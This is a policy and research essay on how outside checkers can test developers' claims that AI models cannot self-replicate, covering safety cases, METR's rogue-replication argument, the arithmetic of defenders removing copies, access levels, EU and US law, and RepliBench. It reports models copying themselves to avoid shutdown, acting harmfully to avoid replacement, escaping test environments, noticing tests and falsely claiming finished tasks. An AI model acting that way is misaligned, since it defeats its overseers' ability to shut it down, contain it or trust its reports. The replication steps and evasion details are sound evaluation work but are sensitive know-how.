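Meta had evidence about self-copying but did not use it in its rating. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, placed the original Muse Spark in a simulated company. The model discovered that its goal conflicted with the company's priorities, that the company would shut it down, and that its replacement was already on a server it could reach. When strongly prompted to achieve its goal, it "often" copied itself to that server and took its replacement's place. Meta considers such tests too simple and artificial to inform its assessment, partly because they lacked realistic monitoring.

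That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a forecast of behaviour in ordinary use. It is a weaker reason to leave the result out of an argument that refers to propensities, because the test gives some evidence of what the model does under strong pressure. Meta does not give a figure for "often". The July report has no section on these emerging risks, so readers cannot tell whether Muse Spark 1.1 would do the same.

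Anthropic's judgements cover a wider category than self-replication. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's (2026) review of the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the eight pathways to harm that Anthropic considered, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A checker interested in replication needs the judgement on the self-exfiltration pathway, because the overall rating could be right even if a model escaped, provided that the escape did not contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

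### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail use safety cases, which consist of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, an argument that breaks this claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. Anyone who disagrees with the main claim then has to say which smaller claim is false, or why the smaller claims together do not establish the main one.

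An inability argument is one form of safety case. For self-replication, it might run as follows:

- **Claim:** with the tools its customers have, the model cannot sustain a growing population of copies on defended computers.
- **Argument:** to do so, it would have to set up a working copy on a machine it does not already control. It fails at this even when it tries its hardest in a test that is easier than any real setting.
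- **Evidence:** the test results, records showing why each run failed, and checks that the cause was not a refusal, a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance.

The argument depends on the test being easier than reality. A model that fails when it has the target's address, no defenders to evade and plenty of time will probably also fail without these advantages. But if the test was harder than reality in some respect, for example because the agent had too small a budget or no internet access, failure is only weak evidence that the model would fail outside the test.

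The premise that the model was trying is the hardest to support. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Meta's evidence makes this look unlikely for Muse Spark 1.1. The model showed awareness of being tested in only 2.2% of its dangerous-capability tests on average, and its scores were in line with its general ability. However, these results are also behavioural, so they cannot rule it out either.

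A developer may never write a safety case for a risk it judges to be low. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta writes one for a model only after finding that the model contributes substantially to a threat scenario, although it also plans to develop some in advance. If Meta rates a model "moderate or lower", the checker will probably have to write the safety case.

### Arguments about ability

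The simplest inability argument is that the model fails at a step in replication, but this works only if the step is unavoidable. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts at CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complex cyberattacks, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. Even if a developer infers from such a low score that a model cannot take over defended machines, the model could rent a server or use an account that somebody had left open to it. A closed model that cannot reach its own weights can also install an open-weight model instead, as in Air and colleagues' experiments. The checker should list the alternatives to each step before accepting that failure at it rules out replication, and only later consider how scores for several steps combine.

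Some developers argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already judged safe. Meta formally identifies a "reference class" of comparable models for every frontier model it develops. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents "retains the same risk thresholds" as the original. Such a comparison works for replication only if somebody tested the older model for it and judged the model correctly. The new model must also be no better at the relevant tasks under the conditions in which people will use it.

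Muse Spark 1.1 shows how quickly such a comparison can fail. In the ten weeks between Meta's two reports, the family's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta had rated the original model's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower, but could not rule out that the new one, before safeguards, was at the "high" threshold. Developers can also connect Muse Spark 1.1 to tools and scaffolds of their choice, whereas the original ran in Meta's own chat product. Meta retested the model and changed the rating, as a checker would want. It would have missed the change if it had relied only on the new model's similarity to the original.

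Small differences also accumulate. METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, with a measured time horizon about 18% longer. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Four steps of that size would nearly double the horizon, though each might look minor. The new model should therefore be compared with the last one that was thoroughly tested, not just with its immediate predecessor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope. Such an extension needs limits precise enough for an outsider to see when a model has passed them.

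### METR's rogue replication argument

A developer without a replication test may argue instead that its model is below a related threshold, such as one for cyberattacks or AI research. In the clearest worked example, METR used software skill as a stand-in for what it calls rogue replication.

METR described this threat model in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, takes from it the idea of systems that acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. In November 2025, METR defined rogue replication as the ability to acquire and maintain the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown by them. The definition does not require growth, so a few hidden copies that covered their own costs would meet it, although they would not count as dangerous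 self-replication. METR still gave the threat high priority at that point, treating rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. The other was AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

METR concluded that models developed over the next six months were "unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources required". Its argument has five parts:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks.
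2. If past trends continue, an aggressive projection for OpenAI's models reaches 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and most reasonable projections stay below 20 hours.
3. Agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.
4. Rogue replication demands reliable performance of much more complex operations, against opponents such as the police and fraud-prevention teams.
5. Models with a horizon below 20 hours are therefore unlikely to manage it.

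METR measured the time horizon, and the second part of the argument is an explicit calculation. The link from software tasks to rogue replication is METR's judgement, based on its experience with earlier agents. METR did not test whether the model could obtain money or keep a server. The judgement was reasonable in 2025, but a checker could not confirm it by repeating METR's measurements.

METR's tasks had also not been shown to measure horizons as long as 20 hours, the limit on which the argument relied. To estimate the longest horizon the tasks could measure, METR combined the best result that any agent achieved on each task into one imaginary agent. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that METR considered flawed, and METR says that this method gives an overestimate.

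METR also relied on OpenAI for several premises, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that the model performed no security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR published these assurances in a table and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The table is still a good model for a safety report, because readers can see how the conclusion depends on OpenAI's assurances.

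The argument covered six months of development, assuming past trends continued, and that period has passed. METR also warned that a breakthrough could invalidate the projection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then examined agents inside four AI companies and judged that they could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust. This finding does not settle whether agents could survive outside a company, but it means that a current argument needs evidence about robustness more than about the ability to start a deployment.

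A threshold for another capability can stand in for one on self-replication only if no model can replicate before reaching it. Zhou and Freeman's work on small models makes this doubtful for an AI research threshold, since a small model might learn to spread long before it could do a researcher's job. A cybersecurity threshold is a closer match, but OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level in August, and Meta cannot rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 has reached such a threshold. Neither developer can now argue that its model is too weak at hacking to replicate.

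The judgement about the stand-in may itself be unsound. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. A replication argument that relied on that conclusion would have the same weakness.

### Arguments about inclination and security

Meta assesses inclination using a test called Agentic Misalignment, in which an agent can take harmful actions to achieve its goal or avoid replacement. The original Muse Spark took such actions in 47.7% of runs. This was below Meta's illustrative limit of 50%, and Meta described the behaviour as within acceptable thresholds. Staying below a limit that high cannot support the claim that a model has no propensity for self-preservation.

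Muse Spark 1.1 did far better, acting harmfully in 1.1% of runs, but in about 79% of runs it also remarked that it might be in a test. Meta replies that even in those runs it acted harmfully only about 4% of the time. These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same runs, because 4% of 79% is about 3.2% of all runs, nearly three times the reported 1.1%. There may be a simple explanation, such as different sets of runs, and the checker should ask for it.

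The argument that the developer has secured the weights is strongest for the largest closed models. Air and colleagues point out that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised equipment to run them. For the argument to hold, the developer must protect the weights from human thieves as well as from the model itself. The argument does not cover an agent that spreads using another model.

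If a few people obtained the weights, the authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, but *The Closing Window* warns that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies. Safety reports can also provide little evidence that weights are secure. In July, Meta described its protection of weights as a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" and referred readers to the April report, without naming any controls or giving any security test results.

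Four weeks later, on 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unauthorised internet access during cybersecurity tests and broken into an outside organisation's systems. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company two days later to question how it isolates test systems, how it detects anomalies and what rules it follows when relaxing safeguards during tests. The incident undermines any premise that Meta's test environments reliably contain the model's actions. It does not show that the weights were at risk, because a model can break out of a test environment without reaching its stored weights.

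### The argument that defenders would remove the copies

A developer could concede that its model can copy itself and still argue that the copies would not last. METR relied partly on this argument in 2025, citing the police and fraud-prevention teams. The argument needs numbers, because defenders may remove many copies but still not enough.

Suppose again that the copies would double every T days if nobody interfered, but that defenders now remove a share r of them each day. The population is then multiplied each day by

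2^(1/T) × (1 − r)

The number of copies holds steady when its daily growth factor, after removals, equals 1. The break-even share of copies removed each day is therefore r = 1 − 2^(−1/T), where T is the doubling time in days. For an illustrative doubling time of three days, r is 1 − 0.794, or about 21%. The table starts with 100 copies.

| Share removed each day | Trend | Copies after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
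| 0% | Doubles every 3 days | 102,400 |
| 10% | Doubles every 5.5 days | About 4,300 |
| 15% | Doubles every 10 days | About 780 |
| 20.6% | Steady | About 100 |
| 25% | Halves every 12 days | About 18 |
| 30% | Halves every 5.5 days | About 2 |

Small changes in the share of copies that defenders remove each day greatly change the outcome. Defenders who remove 15% a day face nearly eight times as many copies after a month, while those who remove 25% have almost won. The break-even share is just as sensitive to the doubling time, and is 50% a day if the copies double daily but 9.4% if they take a week. A developer who writes that defenders "would respond" has not said whether they would remove enough copies each day to stop the growth.

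An average removal rate can also mislead if some copies are harder to reach. Suppose that 90 of the 100 copies are on company servers, where defenders remove 40% a day, and 10 are on household devices, where they remove 5%. Suppose also that each copy spreads only to machines of its own kind. The average removal rate starts at 36.5%, well above break-even, and the population falls to about 46 by the sixth day, so the defenders would appear to be succeeding. But the copies on household devices are still multiplying, so the population then starts to rise and reaches about 2,200 by day 30.

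Experimenters have measured parts of the growth rate. Air and colleagues recorded how long a copy took to make, and Guan and colleagues counted their worm's generations. Neither result is a doubling time for the open internet, because both teams provided the vulnerable machines. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, but they did not measure it.

There is even less evidence for the removal rate. The closest figure is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which is ten days. If each copy had the same chance of detection every day and defenders removed it as soon as they detected it, they would remove 6.7% of copies a day, a third of the rate needed to offset a three-day doubling time. This estimate is rough because it comes from ordinary intrusions. Defenders might work much faster once they knew about an outbreak, or more slowly on devices that nobody inspects.

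*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the concern that no single party could enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved once a population of agents was loose. Companies that deploy agents can cap the number of agents and their total spending beforehand, but these caps do not limit copies on other people's machines. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists detection and early warning among the problems that governments still have to solve.

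A developer might respond that the copies would do little damage even if they survived. *The Closing Window* notes that some systems could spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. The developer's claim is about severity and needs its own evidence, because people would also have time to retrain or misuse copies that nobody can remove.

### What a safety report has to answer

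Before anyone can check a judgement that dangerous self-replication is unlikely, the developer has to answer these questions:

- Does the claim concern making one copy, a chain of copies or a population that grows despite removal, and for which model, tools and safeguards?
- Which arguments does the rating depend on, and would it change if one of them failed?
- If the model fails at a necessary step, what rules out another route, and in what ways was the test easier or harder than reality?
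- If the argument uses an earlier model or a related threshold, what connects it to replication, and when does the comparison expire?
- In which situations did the developer look for attempts to replicate, and how often did the model recognise a test?
- Whose weights does the security argument cover, and which incidents bear on it?
- If defenders are part of the argument, what doubling time and daily removal rate does the developer assume, and on what evidence?
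- Which contrary results did the developer leave out of its rating, and why?

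## Obtaining the access an outside check needs

The developer largely decides what an outside checker can see. The EU, California and New York make developers disclose information about their models, and the EU's Code of Practice also expects outside testing, but none of them gives a private checker the right to test a particular closed model. The checker usually has to negotiate for access, and should know beforehand what access it needs to check each part of the developer's argument.

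### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three bands. With black-box access, a checker can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the numbers inside the model and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). White-box access gives a full view and full control. The table divides access more finely and shows how far each level can test the claims that a model cannot replicate, would not try to and could not get out.

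| Access | Cannot | Would not try | Could not get out | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public product | Can refute the claim but hardly support it | Some evidence, for ordinary use | Very little | Whether a refusal, a filter or a lack of skill caused a failure |
| A version without refusals | Yes | No, because it is not the released model | No | Why runs failed |
| The model's written reasoning | Makes failures easier to explain | In part | No | Anything the model does not write down |
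| Permission to fine-tune | Stronger evidence | Shows how easily training changes behaviour | No | Skills that the extra training did not bring out |
| The weights | The strongest evidence from tests | Some, from activity inside the model | No | How the developer stores and uses the model |
| Internal records of tests, security and use | Checks the developer's own results | Shows behaviour in real work | Yes | Whatever the developer did not record or hand over |

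If a customer's agent replicates using the public product, the model can clearly do so. If the agent fails, a safeguard may have stopped it, and Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can prevent a checker from running enough trials. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an audit should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. Both can be right, but showing that a model cannot self-replicate requires more access than the public product gives.

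Some developers have a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to refuse. Testing this version removes a large source of misleading failures. The model's written reasoning helps to explain the failures that remain. A failed run is evidence of inability if the agent could not get the copied model to load, but not if it stopped because it decided it had gone far enough. The checker should ask for the raw reasoning, because a summary may leave out that decision.

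Fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompting misses, and it imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. Grey-box access may also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text and so help with rare behaviour. If a model begins copying itself in one run out of 10,000, a checker who can only run the model and watch needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). With log-probabilities, the checker can calculate the chance of a particular command directly. The result holds only for that exact command after that exact prompt and reasoning, so the checker still has to think of the right command.

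With the weights, a checker can also look inside the model for signs of deception or hidden abilities. But sharing a closed model's weights creates another copy to protect, which weakens the developer's containment. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the checker can run any process on the model without copying its weights. A replication test doesn't require handing over the closed weights, because the agent being tested can copy an open-weight model instead of itself.

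Internal records are the main evidence for containment, including access logs, incident reports, results of attempted break-ins and transcripts of the model's work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure about a developer's own tests: brief assertions, such as yes-or-no answers; a description of the methods; and full reports with transcripts. OpenAI's assurances to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were mostly brief assertions.

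### Testing without consent: GLM-5.2

An outside checker can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent. The checker can download the weights, run them on any suitable hardware and retrain them. The developer cannot watch the tests, withdraw access, change the model halfway through or hold back the results. Other checkers can repeat the work on exactly the same model. The main obstacle is the cost of the hardware.

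The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 in this way. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from the public website Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

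CAISI measured four things:

- **General ability** in software, science and mathematics was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.
- **Cyber ability** was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. One benchmark gives the model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack it can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5.
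- **Agent security** means resistance to hidden instructions in emails and documents. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, though attacks that CAISI's own system developed did better.
- **Safeguards** were mixed. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack.

CAISI did not report a replication test, and cyber ability is only a proxy for the ability to replicate. A model could be good at exploiting a browser but unable to install a copy of itself or keep a server running. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is still a good reason to test GLM-5.2, because when Opus 4.6 did not refuse, it usually replicated in Air and colleagues' experiment.

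CAISI warns that people can remove trained refusals from open-weight models, but it did not test a version without them. A check of an inability argument should include such a version. A checker who has downloaded the weights may still need information from the developer. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 5–10% lower on mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai supplied for them.

To measure the full ability of three closed models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, however, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off in the same assessment. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' cooperation.

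### What the law gives an outsider

| Law | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | What a private checker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for developers that follow the Code of Practice | Arrange independent tests, with exceptions, and report to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission, through the AI Office | A chance to apply for access, and some protection when publishing |
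| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | The state attorney general | Public documents to check |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish the same documents and file a disclosure statement | The state attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Public documents to check |

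The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks, including loss of control. Evaluators should get adequate access, which "as appropriate" includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get past test results, computing power and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

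A signatory can skip outside testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory can also skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm.

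The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, so it may never have been tested for replication. New frontier models will rarely qualify for this exemption, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. Small models might qualify, which is a weakness in the exemption where replication is concerned, because a small model can run on cheap household devices that cannot hold a large one. A checker can argue that spreading across such devices is a materially different risk and that the exemption should therefore not apply.

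After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe. That access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning. The developer publishes the selection criteria and chooses among the applicants, so it can still turn down a qualified checker. For containment, the Code calls for regular outside security reviews only "as appropriate", and presents them as a remedy for inadequate in-house expertise.

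The closest thing to a right to test is the European Commission's power under Article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An outside checker refused access by a developer can take evidence to the AI Office but cannot compel it to act.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could meet the requirement on evaluators by reporting that nobody outside the company took part. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and empowers government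 bodies to verify their claims. The law does not give other checkers the same role.

The two laws give checkers some leverage because they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a checker shows that a published judgement is wrong, the attorney general can consider bringing a case. In New York, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But a developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, and private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

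The laws also differ on whether and how quickly a developer must report that a model has copied out its own weights. The EU Code treats this as a serious incident, which the developer must report to the AI Office within five days. New York's deadline is 72 hours, but unauthorised copying of weights counts as a critical safety incident there only if it results in death or injury. An escape that causes neither might still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a developer could have strong evidence against its containment claim but no duty under New York's law to report the incident.

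New York nearly required audits as well. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amended law does not. Illinois has since become the first state to require yearly audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028.

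*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Most safety frameworks have no threshold for self-replication, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if nobody had tested its model for self-replication.

Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the proposed Assure Act would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor may see or publish.

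### Keeping the check independent

Developers usually pay for outside audits, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in July would reduce this pressure by barring developers from making payment depend on the findings and barring either side from having a financial stake in the other. Until 2029 the developer could choose any auditor who met these conditions, but after that it would have to choose one accredited by the state. The developer would still choose its own auditor, whereas the state could assign auditors and pay them through a levy similar to the one the RAISE Act already imposes on large developers to cover the cost of state oversight.

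The checker should choose the tests. A developer can reasonably suggest tasks and point out errors, but if it has a veto, it can remove the test its model is most likely to fail. The checker should also keep some tasks private until the test begins, so that nobody can train the model on them. The EU Code helps keep these tasks private afterwards by barring signatories from storing or analysing external evaluators' test runs without permission.

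Outside evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with it before its release. The illustrative replication test described earlier needs 29 runs of 72 hours each, with two defenders on each network. In one week, each network can host two runs, so the checker would need 15 networks and 30 defenders. In 20 business days (four weeks), each network can host nine runs, so four networks and eight defenders would be enough. Either schedule leaves only one day for setup and analysis. A checker with a week will therefore have to use component tests instead or support a much weaker claim.

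If testing before release takes longer, the developer may change the model in the meantime. The agreement should therefore require the developer to identify the version it releases and let the checker repeat a few of the tests on it.

A developer's control over publication can undermine an otherwise independent check. OpenAI had that control over METR's 2025 post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For tests after release, the EU Code bars developers from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally from delaying publication for more than 30 business days. The New York bill would have the verifier, not the developer, publish a summary within 60 days of finishing.

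Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of a containment weakness could help an attacker. The RAISE Act lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the original for five years and describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. Readers still cannot tell whether the removed passages contradict the developer's conclusion. The checker should see the full text and be free to say publicly whether the redactions make the developer's case look stronger than it is.

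### Standards for audits and reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper's summary recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and says audits should cover security and the company's internal use of models. But according to Fortune (2026), the lowest level involves limited access, much like the outside tests AI companies already use. An audit with so little access is unlikely to verify a claim about containment.

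Charnock and colleagues match the level of access to the decision that depends on the evaluation. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update, but they suggest white-box access and comprehensive information when the release of a model depends on the results. This includes cases where a developer releases a model because it has judged that the model cannot replicate. They also discuss AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires enough access to assess the characteristic in question, but does not specify which kinds of access are enough for which tests.

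The EU Code requires a developer to tell the AI Office how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it tried to bring out the model's best performance, and what access it gave outside evaluators. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. Five is too few to reliably find an occasional problem. If one failed run in ten was really a refusal, five randomly chosen failures would contain no refusals about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a private checker should negotiate for all the failed runs.

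### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and that a malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets from one to another, even unintentionally.

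Most of these risks depend on how the developer gives access. It can keep the weights on its own servers, supply accounts that expire, record everything the checker does and show sensitive documents only in its offices. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets without giving the developer control over the checker's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with the risks, though some of the technical tools are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, let a checker work with protected data without seeing all of it, but they require every party to be online at the same time. Because these precautions are available, the risks justify refusing to send a checker the weights but not refusing every form of deeper access.

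Cost is a harder objection to dismiss, because outside tests take up engineers' time and can delay a release. Common standards would shorten negotiations over access, and a single contact person at the company would reduce the disruption. A developer can also save money by giving the deepest access only for the claims its judgement depends on. If the judgement relies on containment, for instance, the checker needs security records more than permission to fine-tune the model.

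The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement but "do not replace" a company's own safety processes. This is true, because outsiders cannot watch a model throughout its development, but it does not justify giving them less access.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had a different objection to the Illinois law. It warned that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the bill. TechNet's concern is reasonable for self-replication, where auditors have few published thresholds to apply. Developers could do much to resolve it by agreeing on a testable claim before the audit begins.

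## Testing the steps of self-replication one by one

Once a checker has a testable claim and access to the model, component tests, which each cover a single step, are the least resource-intensive way to start. Testers can repeat them many times, see which step the model failed, and avoid running an agent that actually spreads. The checker has to work out separately what the results imply about the whole process, which depends on how the steps fit together.

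### RepliBench

The best-known component tests are in the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which Black and colleagues released in April 2025. They chose the tasks with a modified form of fault tree analysis. Engineers use this method to find out how a system could fail: they start from the failure and ask what would have to happen first, then ask the same about each answer. Black and colleagues started from a model that replicates by itself, and worked back to four areas of ability, 20 task families and 86 individual tasks. (The institute's announcement gives 86 in a caption but 65 in its main text, so a checker who receives RepliBench results should ask which tasks the tester ran.)

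| Area | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider, or pass a simple identity check with a fabricated ID | Strong on providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, complete failure on the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Weak against the more realistic defences |
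| Replicating onto computers | Set up copies across a network, each of which can do the same task again | Weak |
| Persistence | Build software that controls a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Weak, especially at setting up robust agents from scratch |

Black and colleagues simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies wherever they could. This makes the tests safe and repeatable, but it can distort the results in both directions. A real provider might detect fraud and close the account a day later, which a simulated one won't do, so a pass may overstate what the model could do outside the test. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, which understates their ability. Others claimed to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action. Testers therefore have to grade a run by inspecting the machines and accounts,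 not by relying on the agent's report.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested, scored above 50% on pass@10 (the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts) in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest version of each family, it did so in 9 of the 20. The institute expected the failures on the identity check to be short-lived, because developers had released much better image generators since the tests. Such advances could remove this obstacle even though they have little to do with replication.

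### What pass@10 measures

Pass@k is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A pass@10 of 50%, the mark that Black and colleagues used, corresponds to a success rate per attempt of p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. A model can therefore reach that mark while failing about 14 attempts out of 15.

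The same score could also come from a much more reliable model. If a model always solves half the tasks in a family and never solves the rest, its average pass@10 and its success rate per attempt are both 50%. For a family with an average pass@10 of 50%, the average success rate per attempt can range from 6.7% to 50%. The checker needs the number of attempts and successes on each task to tell these cases apart and to judge how firm the estimate is. For example, a single success in 20 attempts gives an estimated pass@10 of 50%, because a random ten of those attempts would include the success half the time.

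The right value of k depends on whether a failure would stop the agent from trying again. If one cloud provider turns an agent away, it can try nine others, so pass@10 is a fair measure of its ability to get an account. But an agent that sets off an alarm while copying weights out of a data centre is unlikely to get ten attempts.

The number of attempts allowed at each step matters most when several steps have to succeed in a row. Suppose replication took four steps and the model had a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt at a step. It would complete all four in about one in 50,000 runs if it had one attempt per step, but in about one in 16 if it had up to ten. A developer who cites low single-attempt scores as evidence that its model can't self-replicate should explain what would stop the model from trying again.

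### Later results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results over time for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These appear to be plain success rates rather than pass@10 scores, and they leave out nine families, so they are not directly comparable with the April results.

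Models with very different abilities can also average 60%. One might succeed 60% of the time in every family, while another might succeed 95% of the time in seven families and never in the other four. If one of those four were a necessary step, the second model could not replicate at all. The institute's breakdown by area is more useful. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to replicate onto computers and keep their access to them.

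The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reproduces the institute's 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which show the same pattern. The report concluded that current systems could not use several such abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Within months, Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues had each demonstrated chains of replication. Their targets were undefended, so the report may still have been right about real environments, but models could clearly combine the steps.

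Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of RepliBench as evidence. They found it a reasonable measure of the intended ability, but advised caution about how much of that ability it covers and how well the results apply to real settings. They counted it as weak evidence against autonomous replication, and the experiment in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* as weak evidence for it. Because the two conflict, they called the overall case "speculative".

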